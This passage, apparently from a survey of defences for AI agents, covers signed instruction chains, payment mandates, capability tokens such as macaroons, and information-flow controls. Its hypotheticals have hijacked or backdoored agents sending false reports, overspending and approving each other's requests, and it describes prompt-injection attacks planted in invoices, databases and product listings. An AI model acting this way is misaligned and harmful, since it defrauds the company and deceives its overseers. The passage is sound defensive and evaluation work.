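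Weng and colleagues describe two attacks on this process. In one, an outsider rewrites the scheduling request so that the data agent tries to read a confidential purchase contract. B₃ permits only three kinds of record, so the gate blocks the attempt. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in the tax database. The instructions end up in the report, the human reviewer misses them, and they cause the control agent to try to email confidential data to the attacker. By then the agent may only retrieve the approved report or submit it to A and B, so the gate blocks the email.

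The gate would not stop the hidden text from changing a figure in the report, because submitting a false report to A and B matches B₆ just as well as submitting a correct one. Only the reviewer can catch the error, and the attack depends on the reviewer having already missed something.

How strictly the gate compares arguments depends on their type. Account numbers and web addresses must match byte for byte. The gate compares some lists as sets because their order doesn't matter. For a list of payments, it must also count repeats, because two identical charges of €200 are not the same as one.

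Weng and colleagues also tested which parts of the system were necessary. They swapped two blocks of a five-step order, changed one byte, and added an unsigned block at the end. A version that checked only the signature at the start accepted all three changes, while checking the hash chain caught them all. This is expected because the signature covers the first hash and the number of blocks, and the signature-only version didn't compare the blocks with either.

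The signed part, as described, has no nonce, expiry time or recipient, so someone could submit the whole valid chain a second time. In this example that would produce a duplicate report, but a chain that pays invoice 17 would pay it twice. The signature covers B₁ through its hash, so the signer could put the missing fields in B₁, and the gate could check them before releasing anything else.

### What the theorems assume

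Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting the gate to allow an action that no released template permits. If L is the set of permitted actions, then for any action a that a hijacked agent proposes,

Pr[the gate allows a, and a is not in L] ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the hash, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signature or find two blocks with the same hash. It also assumes that all untrusted content stays outside the signed part. The wider design relies on staff keeping their keys safe, on trustworthy cryptographic hardware, and on a gate that compares arguments correctly. It also needs every route to the tools to go through the gate.

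None of these assumptions is about the model's behaviour, so the theorem applies both to a model with a hidden trigger and to one that has read a malicious invoice. Weng and colleagues tested only the second case.

But the theorem doesn't limit how large L can be. If the signer leaves the payment date open, an agent with a secret loyalty to one supplier can pay that supplier early every time, and each payment will match its template.

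### What the tests found

Weng and colleagues ran NCS on AgentDojo with four models. Each cell shows the result without the gate and then with it.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |
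| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |

As with FATH, the percentages fit a test of 36 cases, so DeepSeek-Chat's drop from 83.3% to 75.0% would be three tasks. The true loss in usefulness could be somewhat larger or close to nothing. Zero successful attacks in 36 cases would also be weak evidence of security, since a defence that failed 5% of the time would get that result about one time in six. The stronger evidence is the argument based on how the gate works, and the test mainly shows that the code works that way.

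The 8.3% that remained with GPT-4o-mini came from a single attacker goal, which was to get the agent to mention the Riverside View Hotel in its answer. The agent can do that without calling a tool, so the gate could not block it.

A second test was closer to the problem of invoice 17. In 85 cases, the attacker tried to make the agent use the right tool with the wrong arguments, for example to pay $500 to a stranger instead of an $85 utility bill. Without the gate, this worked in 51.8% of cases on DeepSeek-Chat and in all of them on GPT-4o-mini. It worked in 9.4% of cases on GPT-5 Reasoning, but that model produced a usable tool call in only 12 cases, and eight of those had the attacker's arguments. With the gate, no attack succeeded on any of the three models. This result was almost certain in advance because the signed templates contained the correct arguments.

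Weng and colleagues also tested text that an algorithm had optimised against the model, which raised the attack success rate on Llama3-8B from 3% to 84%. With the gate in place, the rate was zero, even though the model still proposed the attacker's tool call in 76% of cases. The main attraction of this approach is that the payment stays safe even when the attack on the model succeeds. However, the algorithm was optimising for control of the model's output. A cleverer attacker would look for harmful calls that fit the signed template, and this test didn't include any.

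NCS reduced the agent's performance more clearly on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of longer office tasks in a simulated company. With no attack, the agent fully completed five of 30 tasks without NCS and four with it, and its average partial score fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. When the researchers planted malicious files, the agent without NCS followed them in six tasks and completed only one task. With NCS, it followed none and completed four tasks.

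Checking a complete chain took less than 1.2 milliseconds. Under attack, though, the agent took about 18 times as long as usual, because it had to replan after each refusal. An attacker who can't get a payment through may still be able to delay the accounts department's work.

The closest competitor was Progent, which enforces a policy about what the agent's tools may do. On DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, Progent let some attacks through, which Weng and colleagues attribute to loose policies that the models had written. With a stronger model, Kimi 2.6, neither system allowed an unauthorised tool call. With Kimi, NCS completed more banking tasks under attack (86.8% versus 77.1%), while Progent completed more office tasks (88.0% versus 76.0%).

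So signing every step had no measurable security advantage once the model could write a good policy. Signing does let a person set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted, but that person has to know the right steps beforehand, which is easier in a benchmark than in most office work.

### A robot and a printed notice

Chepuri and Srivastava apply the same procedure to robots. In their example, a hospital worker signs a mission for a robot to take a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, so a system that checks only for collisions and excessive speed would let the robot go there.

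AuthGuard-R refuses, because the signed destination is Station 101 and the camera has no authority to change it. The gate records the source of each piece of information and limits which fields each source may change. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but only a newly signed mission can change where the package goes. If the notice is genuine, the delivery has to wait for someone to sign, and in a hospital that delay could matter. For emergencies, Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for help.

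Two models served as planners in tests of the gate. In 120 trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected change 23 times and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B followed it 86 times. The gate refused all 109 resulting actions. In a separate set of hand-written cases, it accepted all seven harmless actions. Seven is too few to tell how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work, and the trials didn't involve a physical robot or a full simulator.

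During development, the gate wrongly accepted a planner's proposal to return to base. The mission should have allowed this only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but nobody had put that condition into the signed mission. Once the researchers added it, the gate refused the same action.

### Signing prompts and an agent's memory

The accounts agent may write new prompts as it works, for itself or for other agents. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing these too. Each new prompt carries the signatures of its parent prompt and of the user's original request, and it can't have more permissions than its parent. A gate at each tool checks the signature and the permissions before anything runs.

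The agent signs the new prompts with its own key, so a hijacked agent can produce a correctly signed malicious prompt. The signature only identifies the agent that wrote the prompt, and the limit on permissions is what protects the company.

Rajagopalan and Rao also protect the agent's record of what has happened so far. After each tool call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

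where σ is the signature on the call. If someone inserts "User has admin role" into the conversation history, the hashes no longer match. A sequence number stops anyone from reusing an old request. The record can also contain signed proof that an earlier step took place, so that a tool refuses to export customer data until another tool has anonymised it.

This chain shows that the history is complete and unaltered, but it does not verify that the contents are true. If the agent opens a malicious invoice with a tool it is allowed to use, the invoice's text enters the record as a legitimate result.

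*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies the same approach to every exchange between agents, tools, data sources and models, across nine common agent frameworks. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform both designs build on.

The results for both designs are perfect, which calls for some caution. The work on prompts reports 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack, but it lists only one representative attack for each. One category covers malicious requests in innocent wording, such as asking for "authentication files" instead of credentials. The defence there includes a language model that scores how far a prompt has drifted from the user's request, a layer Rajagopalan and Rao call advisory, so a perfect score in that category can't rest on cryptography alone. The work on workflows reports no misses and no false positives in 174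 test cases. Neither result shows what an independent attacker with time to study the system could do.

### Payments with valid signatures that nobody wanted

Google's 2025 Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for agents that shop on a person's behalf. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

The protocol uses signed records called mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how the current version works when the user is present:

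1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. Software without a language model shows the details to the user, who approves them.
3. The checkout mandate tells the merchant that the user agreed to the purchase. The payment mandate tells the payment companies that the user agreed to pay.
4. Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a different cart.

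To let the agent make purchases on its own, the user signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as permitted shops and a price range, and include the agent's public key. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

To prevent double payment, AP2 forbids the shopping agent from creating overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt that reports an error. But a hijacked agent can ignore this rule, so the agent can't be responsible for its own limits. The merchant and payment companies have to reject a closed mandate they have seen before and track how much the agent has already spent under an open one.

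Attackers can get around all of these checks by influencing the purchase before anyone signs it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this with prompt injection and concluded that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produces it. The test consisted of only ten trials of one shopping task on one model, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026).

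Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests, in which a dishonest merchant controls only the text of its product listings. They tried three attacks on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

- An instruction in the listing got the agent to look up another user's payment methods in 90% of trials.
- An instruction to change the cart, so that it no longer matched what the user had seen, worked in 56%.
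- A false statement about stock or about how two products were related got the agent to choose a more expensive item in 73.3%.

The false statement is the hardest attack to defend against because it isn't an instruction. A model trained to ignore commands in documents may still act on a false claim that the cheaper shoes are sold out and choose the more expensive pair. The cart matches the listing and the advertised price, and every signature is valid. A user who approves the purchase in person sees an accurate description of the more expensive shoes. The attack worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company, so training can apparently help.

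The payment lookup happens before there is a cart, so no mandate can cover it. Louck and colleagues built a defence that keeps user identifiers away from the agent, so it can't ask for someone else's details. The defence also compares each line of the cart with the listing. These checks stopped both instruction attacks without blocking any honest purchases. For the false statement, the defence can only point out spending that the user hasn't authorised and ask for confirmation.

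In a broader review of the protocol, Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine. Their results therefore show that these threats are possible, but don't measure how often they affect real shoppers.

### What the order leaves out

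In three of these designs, the gate worked as designed, but a missing rule counted as permission. AuthGuard-R let the robot go back to base because nobody had encoded the battery condition. In *Authenticated Workflows*, an absent policy adds no restrictions. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present built its mandates without constraints, and the accompanying software finds no violation when there are no constraints.

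A company can prevent some of these failures by requiring certain fields. For example, its gate could reject any payment order that lacks an amount, an account or an expiry time. Required fields wouldn't have helped the robot, because a general rule can't cover every condition that a particular mission needs.

A signature also doesn't show that the order is a good one. If the manager has misread the invoice and signs for €15,000 instead of €1,500, the gate will insist on the larger amount. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a proof that an action satisfies a written policy. The method turns the policy into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the policy holds. Suppose the policy is that the amount a must equal the invoiced amount a₀, and that the account p must equal the approved account p₀. With account numbers as integers,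 this becomes

(a − a₀)² + (p − p₀)² = 0

Neither square can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. To allow either of two accounts, a policy multiplies their terms, since a product is zero when either factor is zero. The agent then supplies a short cryptographic proof that the polynomial is zero.

For a single payment, a gate can just compare the numbers. The proof would be more useful if the calculation were long, or if the company had to convince a bank, without revealing its accounts, that it had followed the policy. The proof would catch the manager's €15,000, provided a₀ came from a reliable record. But Gabbay points out that a certificate can't show that the policy itself was right. The proposal is also still a mathematical outline rather than a working system.

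Text can still leak through a gate that inspects only tool calls, as the hotel example showed. A permitted tool call can also leak information if it has room for free text. Suppose the manager signs an order to email the supplier a payment confirmation but doesn't specify the wording. A hijacked agent could then include the payroll figures, even though the tool and the recipient would both be correct. Fixed wording would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't answer the supplier's questions.

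Open-ended tasks are the biggest limitation. The manager can sign the steps for a payment or a quarterly report in advance because they are the same every time. Nobody can do this for "find out why our shipping costs rose", where each step depends on what the last one found. Weng and colleagues exclude research and coding assistants for this reason. They suggest signing such an agent's steps as it takes them, which gives the company a reliable record of what the agent did. This signature doesn't authorise a step unless a person approves it, and a person who has to approve hundreds of steps will probably stop reading them.

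The alternative is to sign limits instead of steps, as AP2 does when the user is absent. The agent can then choose its own steps within those limits, but anyone who can influence the agent can exploit that freedom. If a user signs a limit of €100 for running shoes and a suitable pair costs €60, a dishonest listing can lead the agent to overpay by up to €40 without breaking any rule that the gate can check.

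## Capability tokens that limit what a command can permit

The accounts agent may pass parts of its work to other agents, and the manager can't sign a new order for each of them. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that specifies which actions its holder may take, and within what limits. The holder can pass on a narrower version without going back to the manager, but not a wider one. This narrowing is usually called attenuation.

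### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

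Checking identity didn't help, because the operating system correctly identified the program trying to write as the compiler, which had permission. The problem was that the compiler had permissions from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for each file.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the user would have to hand over another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it.

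An accounts agent with a permanent login to the company's bank is in the same position as the compiler. The bank checks that a transfer comes from the agent, and the check passes even if the small print on an invoice led the agent to choose the account. If the agent has only a token to pay one supplier up to €100, the small print can still lead it to try another account, but the token doesn't permit that payment.

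*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proved that access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, although they can look like the same table stored by resource in one case and by holder in the other.

Capabilities protect an agent less than they would have protected the compiler. The compiler was ordinary code that would always use the right capability for each file, but an attacker can cause a language model to pick the wrong one. The agent should therefore hold only the tokens its current task needs.

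### How a macaroon gets narrower

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built a capability token from HMAC. Suppose the company's payment service has a secret key k. To issue a macaroon, it chooses an identifier id and computes

s₀ = HMAC(k, id)

For each restriction c₁, c₂ and so on, it then computes

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions in plain text and only the last value, sₙ. Each value is the key for computing the next, so anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction by computing sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(sₙ, cₙ₊₁). They then pass on the longer list with sₙ₊₁ and keep sₙ to themselves.

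The recipient can't remove the new restriction, because the shorter list is valid only with sₙ. Computing sₙ from sₙ₊₁ would require recovering an HMAC key from the HMAC's output, which is infeasible. Changing or reordering the restrictions also changes the last value.

When an agent presents the macaroon, the payment service recomputes the chain from k and compares the result with the last value. It then checks the request against every restriction. If an agent adds "up to €10,000" below "up to €500", the macaroon will still be genuine, but a payment of €600 will fail because it breaks the earlier limit.

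A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, a macaroon might work only with a second macaroon that the company's login service issues to confirm that the manager is still logged in. The second macaroon could expire within seconds.

### Biscuit and OAuth Token Exchange

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires k. Biscuit, a later format, uses digital signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of restrictions, which includes a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder can use that key to sign another block, which contains the next public key. Any service that knows the issuer's public key can check the chain. Biscuit also has a small logic language for restrictions (Kuri, 2025, *Vouchsafe*).

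OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password, handles delegation through a central server. Under its Token Exchange standard from 2020, an agent sends its token to the server and requests a new one for the sub-agent. The server can refuse, and it can record who delegated what. But it has to handle a request for every delegation, and the new token is narrower only if the agent requests that or the server's rules require it.

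| | Macaroon | Biscuit | OAuth Token Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow a token | Any holder | Any holder | The central server |
| Who can check it | The issuing service | Anyone with the issuer's public key | A service that trusts the central server |
| Main drawback | Other services must ask the issuer | Larger tokens and slower checks | A network request for each delegation |

### Three agents and one supplier

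At 10:00 the manager allows the accounts agent to pay up to €500 in total to three listed suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, within an hour. The accounts agent asks a purchasing agent to deal with Birch, and the purchasing agent asks a payment agent to pay one small bill. The payment service issues the first macaroon, and the agents narrow it themselves.

| Holder | New restriction | Last value in its macaroon |
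|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | c₁: Alder, Birch or Cedar; €500 in total; before 11:00 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Purchasing agent | c₂: Birch only | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
| Payment agent | c₃: €100 in total | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

The payment service takes Birch's account number from the company's own records, so an agent can't substitute another.

The service also has to keep a running total, because a macaroon can't record how much its holders have spent. The service should count each payment towards both the €100 limit and the original €500 limit, which it can do because all the copies share an identifier. Otherwise the purchasing agent could give ten sub-agents limits of €100 each, and they could spend €1,000 with valid macaroons.

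Now suppose that a malicious invoice hijacks the payment agent, or that a trigger activates a backdoor in its weights. The payment service applies the same limits in both cases. The payment agent can still:

- pay Birch up to €100 that the company doesn't owe, in one payment or several;
- fail to pay a bill that is due;
- give its macaroon to someone else, who can then use it in the same way;
- hide information in a free-text field, such as the payment reference;
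- read the earlier restrictions, which reveal the other suppliers and the €500 limit;
- send a false report to the purchasing agent;
- use any other permissions it has, such as access to an email account.

It can't pay Alder, Cedar or a stranger, spend more than €100, or make a payment after 11:00. It also can't turn its macaroon back into the purchasing agent's.

The false report could do the most damage. If the payment agent writes that Birch's bill was really for €400, the purchasing agent might use its own macaroon to pay the difference. If all the agents run on the same backdoored model, the report could also carry the trigger to the accounts agent. Therefore, the manager should treat the full €500 as the amount at risk, even though the payment agent can spend only €100.

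### Stolen tokens

A plain macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. An agent might leak one by writing it to a log or by following an injected instruction to include it in a message.

OAuth has two standards for binding a token to a key. With DPoP, the token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and the agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. Mutual TLS instead binds the token to the certificate the software uses for the encrypted connection. Either way, a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Madden (2024) notes that a macaroon can include OAuth's key-binding field as a restriction.

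The private key has to stay out of the model's input, or an attacker could steal it along with the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a credential wallet, a separate program that uses the keys for the agent without revealing them. The paper also recommends that the wallet give the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't work out its rules by trial and error. It presents the design but reports no tests of it.

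Binding a token to a key doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own token, because the wallet will sign the agent's requests as usual.

Cancelling a token is difficult if services check it offline, because they may not receive the cancellation. Subramanian and Sengupta think looking up each token's status over the network is usually worth the delay. Short lifetimes also help. In the example, a stolen macaroon stops working at 11:00 even if no one has noticed the theft.

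### Tests of two token systems

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a November 2026 system that issues a new token for each action. The agent proposes a tool call and chooses a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then runs seven checks, such as whether the agent has taken the required earlier steps and whether the new permission would form a forbidden combination with one the agent already holds. If the call passes, the engine signs a token, and a separate gateway checks the token before running the call. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

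An agent can delegate a token only for the same action and resource. If b is the number of calls it allows, e its expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, the sub-agent's token must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

AgentCap also checks where important values came from. A payment's recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If an account number appears only in a supplier's invoice, the engine refuses the payment.

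On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. On InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to influence the agent's text. Others used values that the policy didn't check or came through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

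These are strong results, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions. Few companies know their agents' future tasks that well. The researchers tested the benchmarks' standard attacks and five scenarios they scripted themselves, and left attackers who adapt to AgentCap for future work.

AgentCap's trust score might help an attacker. Each agent's score starts at 0.8, and each refused request multiplies it by 0.7. A normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal actions to qualify again. A supplier who tricked the agent into proposing a single forbidden payment could stop it from paying anyone for some time. The benchmark scores under attack don't show this kind of loss, so the policies in those tests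 may have been less strict.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. Their system sends every delegation and tool call through a broker. The broker is ordinary software that issues narrower, short-lived tokens and binds each one to the receiving agent's identity. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

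The broker resisted 11 attacks that Dantuluri and Sundi devised, including removing a restriction and using a token after its parent was revoked. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a random guess has practically no chance of matching an HMAC, so this mainly shows that the code had no obvious bug.

In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one bearer token. The 1.5 is just the average size of the generated tasks. The more useful finding is that this number doesn't grow as the company connects more tools.

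None of these tests used a live model. In a further test, as Dantuluri and Sundi had expected, an attacker who could present the victim's identity could use a stolen token, so binding a token to an agent is only as secure as the method for identifying that agent.

### Who decides how narrow a token should be

A macaroon can't become broader, but it may be too broad to begin with. In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) try to choose the initial permissions automatically. When a user asks "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", a small text-matching model compares the question with descriptions of all the permissions in the company's systems. The central identity server puts the closest matches into a macaroon, up to a fixed maximum k, and the agents narrow it further as they delegate.

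In a test with 1,217 permissions and k set to 10, 90.9% of requests received every permission they needed. This is far safer than giving an agent all the user's permissions, but about three quarters of the permissions granted were unnecessary. Setting k to 3 cut the unnecessary share to 40% but left about a third of requests without a permission they needed. These figures count every permission equally, even though an unnecessary permission to send money is much more dangerous than one to read a calendar.

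CAPMAS assumes that the software around each agent is honest, even if the model makes mistakes or follows an injected instruction. Veski and colleagues measured speed, token size and the choice of permissions, but didn't test any attacks. Narrowing a token was up to 30 times faster with CAPMAS than with OAuth Token Exchange. In their working prototype, however, model calls took about 10 of the 10.8 seconds of an average request, so users would hardly notice the difference today.

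*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which Weng and colleagues compared with their signed instruction chains, has a language model write policies that limit the agent's tool calls. Each policy consists of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow a transfer if the recipient is Birch and the amount is at most €100", and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted.

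The agent may discover later that it needs another tool, so the model can propose a new policy P′ to replace the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If so, the new policy is no broader than the old one, and the software adopts it automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it. Progent is similar to a macaroon in this respect, but its limits can also be widened when the task requires it.

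With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test simulated a careless user by automatically approving every broader policy. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was fairly light.

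Two other researchers, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, found that Progent's policies interfere with ordinary work. On the same AgentDojo tasks, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed 68.0% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap because only its policies were handwritten.

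*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found worse results. Neither Progent nor a control modelled on CaMeL clearly reduced attack success across five models. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the benchmark reports usefulness. The tests used adapted versions that worked at the level of shell commands, so the results may be weak evidence about the original systems.

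A policy can be too strict for legitimate work and still leave room for an attack. "Pay the usual suppliers" doesn't say who they are or how much to pay them, so a model writing a policy from it has to guess. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests and mistaken approvals can both leave an agent with too many permissions. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs.

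### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL and FIDES limit an agent's actions according to where its information came from. CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. For "pay invoice 17", it could work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the manager's order and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the company's records and makes the payment.
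2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks which sources each value came from and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

The small print can't add a second payment, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing it. But the small print can still change the amount that the second model returns, so the company needs a rule or a spending limit to guard against that.

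A trigger on the invoice would also reach only the model without tools. But CaMeL trusts the planning model. If the trigger is in the manager's order or the tool descriptions, a backdoored planning model could write a harmful program, and the software would treat it as the manager's plan. A capability token would still limit what that program could spend.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent combines data x and y, the result is untrusted when either of them is, and its permitted readers are

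R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Software outside the model then applies two rules. The agent can't take a consequential action under the influence of untrusted data, and it can't send data to anyone who isn't a permitted reader. The second rule would stop a hijacked agent from emailing payroll figures to a supplier, even if it reworded them.

The first rule could make an agent almost useless, since nearly every task involves reading something untrusted. FIDES therefore hides some untrusted data from the planning model, as CaMeL does. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2% of tasks with no attack. With rules based on where each piece of data came from, it completed 62.5%. The standard agent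 reads everything into one context, so the lower figure may show how much the labels limit an agent that lacks FIDES's method of hiding data.

CaMeL can also make an agent much less useful. In attack cases generated for *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages are consistent with only 40 cases, so the security difference could be as small as two attacks, but the difference in task completion is too large to be chance.

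CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents handled this text safely as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted order and sent the email.

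Multi-CaMeL addresses this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Despite its low rate on the benchmark, ordinary CaMeL failed against an attack designed to exploit this weakness. A capability token that let the notification agent contact only Julie on Slack would have blocked the email too.

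Microsoft made FIDES available to ordinary developers by adding it to its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers still have to decide which sources to trust and who may read what, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

### What the standards cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its July 2026 authorization rules build on OAuth and, according to Dantuluri and Sundi, tie each token to a particular server, so a token for the calendar server doesn't work at the bank's server. But the rules don't require a token to become narrower when one agent delegates to another, and they don't provide a record of the whole chain of agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao add that MCP has no standard way to check the purpose of each call or the source of its arguments.

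The IETF, which develops internet standards, has several relevant drafts. Subramanian and Sengupta describe an Agent Authorization Profile, which would extend OAuth with capability-style permissions for agents. Two other drafts, the Agent Name Service and the Agent Identity Registry System, cover verifying agents' identities. All three drafts may still change. Macaroons have no formal standard, as Madden points out, so services from different companies may be unable to interpret each other's restrictions.

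Existing standards cover most of the separate parts, including delegation, key binding and short lifetimes, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines them for agents that delegate to other agents. They also found that none of three popular tools for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limits delegated permissions by default, so the developer has to add those limits.

Many live systems lack much simpler protections. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet offered tools without any authentication. Narrowing an agent's token does not limit what the agent can do on a server that never checks the token. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

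## Who may sign, and what happens when a signer is compromised

A valid signature on "pay invoice 17" shows only that the signer had the manager's key. The signer may be a thief, or a manager who is paying off a friend. An article in War on the Rocks about nuclear launch codes distinguishes authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. A thief has only the ability to give orders, while a bad-faith manager also has formal authority, though the order itself may be unlawful.

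Identity schemes for agents don't necessarily settle who may sign or what happens when a signer is compromised. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) ties each agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time, but leaves stolen employee credentials out of its threat model. A company can still limit the damage from any one key by deciding which orders the key can authorise, when a second person must agree, and how quickly others can cancel the key.

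### A command protocol for the accounts agent

The example rules below borrow details from several 2026 designs. The company has five key holders: the finance manager, two directors, the head of security and an outside trustee.

| Order | Who may propose it | Who must approve it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier up to €5,000 | Accounts staff or the agent | The finance manager | One day |
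| Pay more, or pay a new supplier | Accounts staff | The finance manager and a director | One day |
| Stop all payments | Any key holder | Nobody else | Until the holders restart them |
| Restart payments, raise a limit or replace a key holder | Any key holder | Three of the five | One hour |

The proposer and the approver have to be different people. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, applies this rule even to senior reviewers, who can't publish a version they wrote. It enforces the rule in the interface that changes a document's status, so nobody can get around it by modifying the app on their own computer.

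Two agents can't satisfy a rule that requires approval from two people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and may fall for the same malicious inputs.

The finance manager can sign a standing permission for ordinary work. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), this is a mandate that lists the agent's key, the services it may use, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Each later request indicates whether the agent is within its mandate and whether a person has approved that specific action, and includes a counter that only goes up.

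Emergencies also need a rule, because wages may fall due when only two holders are reachable. The holders could sign an order in advance that lets any two of them repeat last month's payroll. The order should fix the amounts and accounts, since Chepuri and Srivastava warn against broad approvals that people can reuse. They also expect that waiting for supervisors may take longer than the cryptography.

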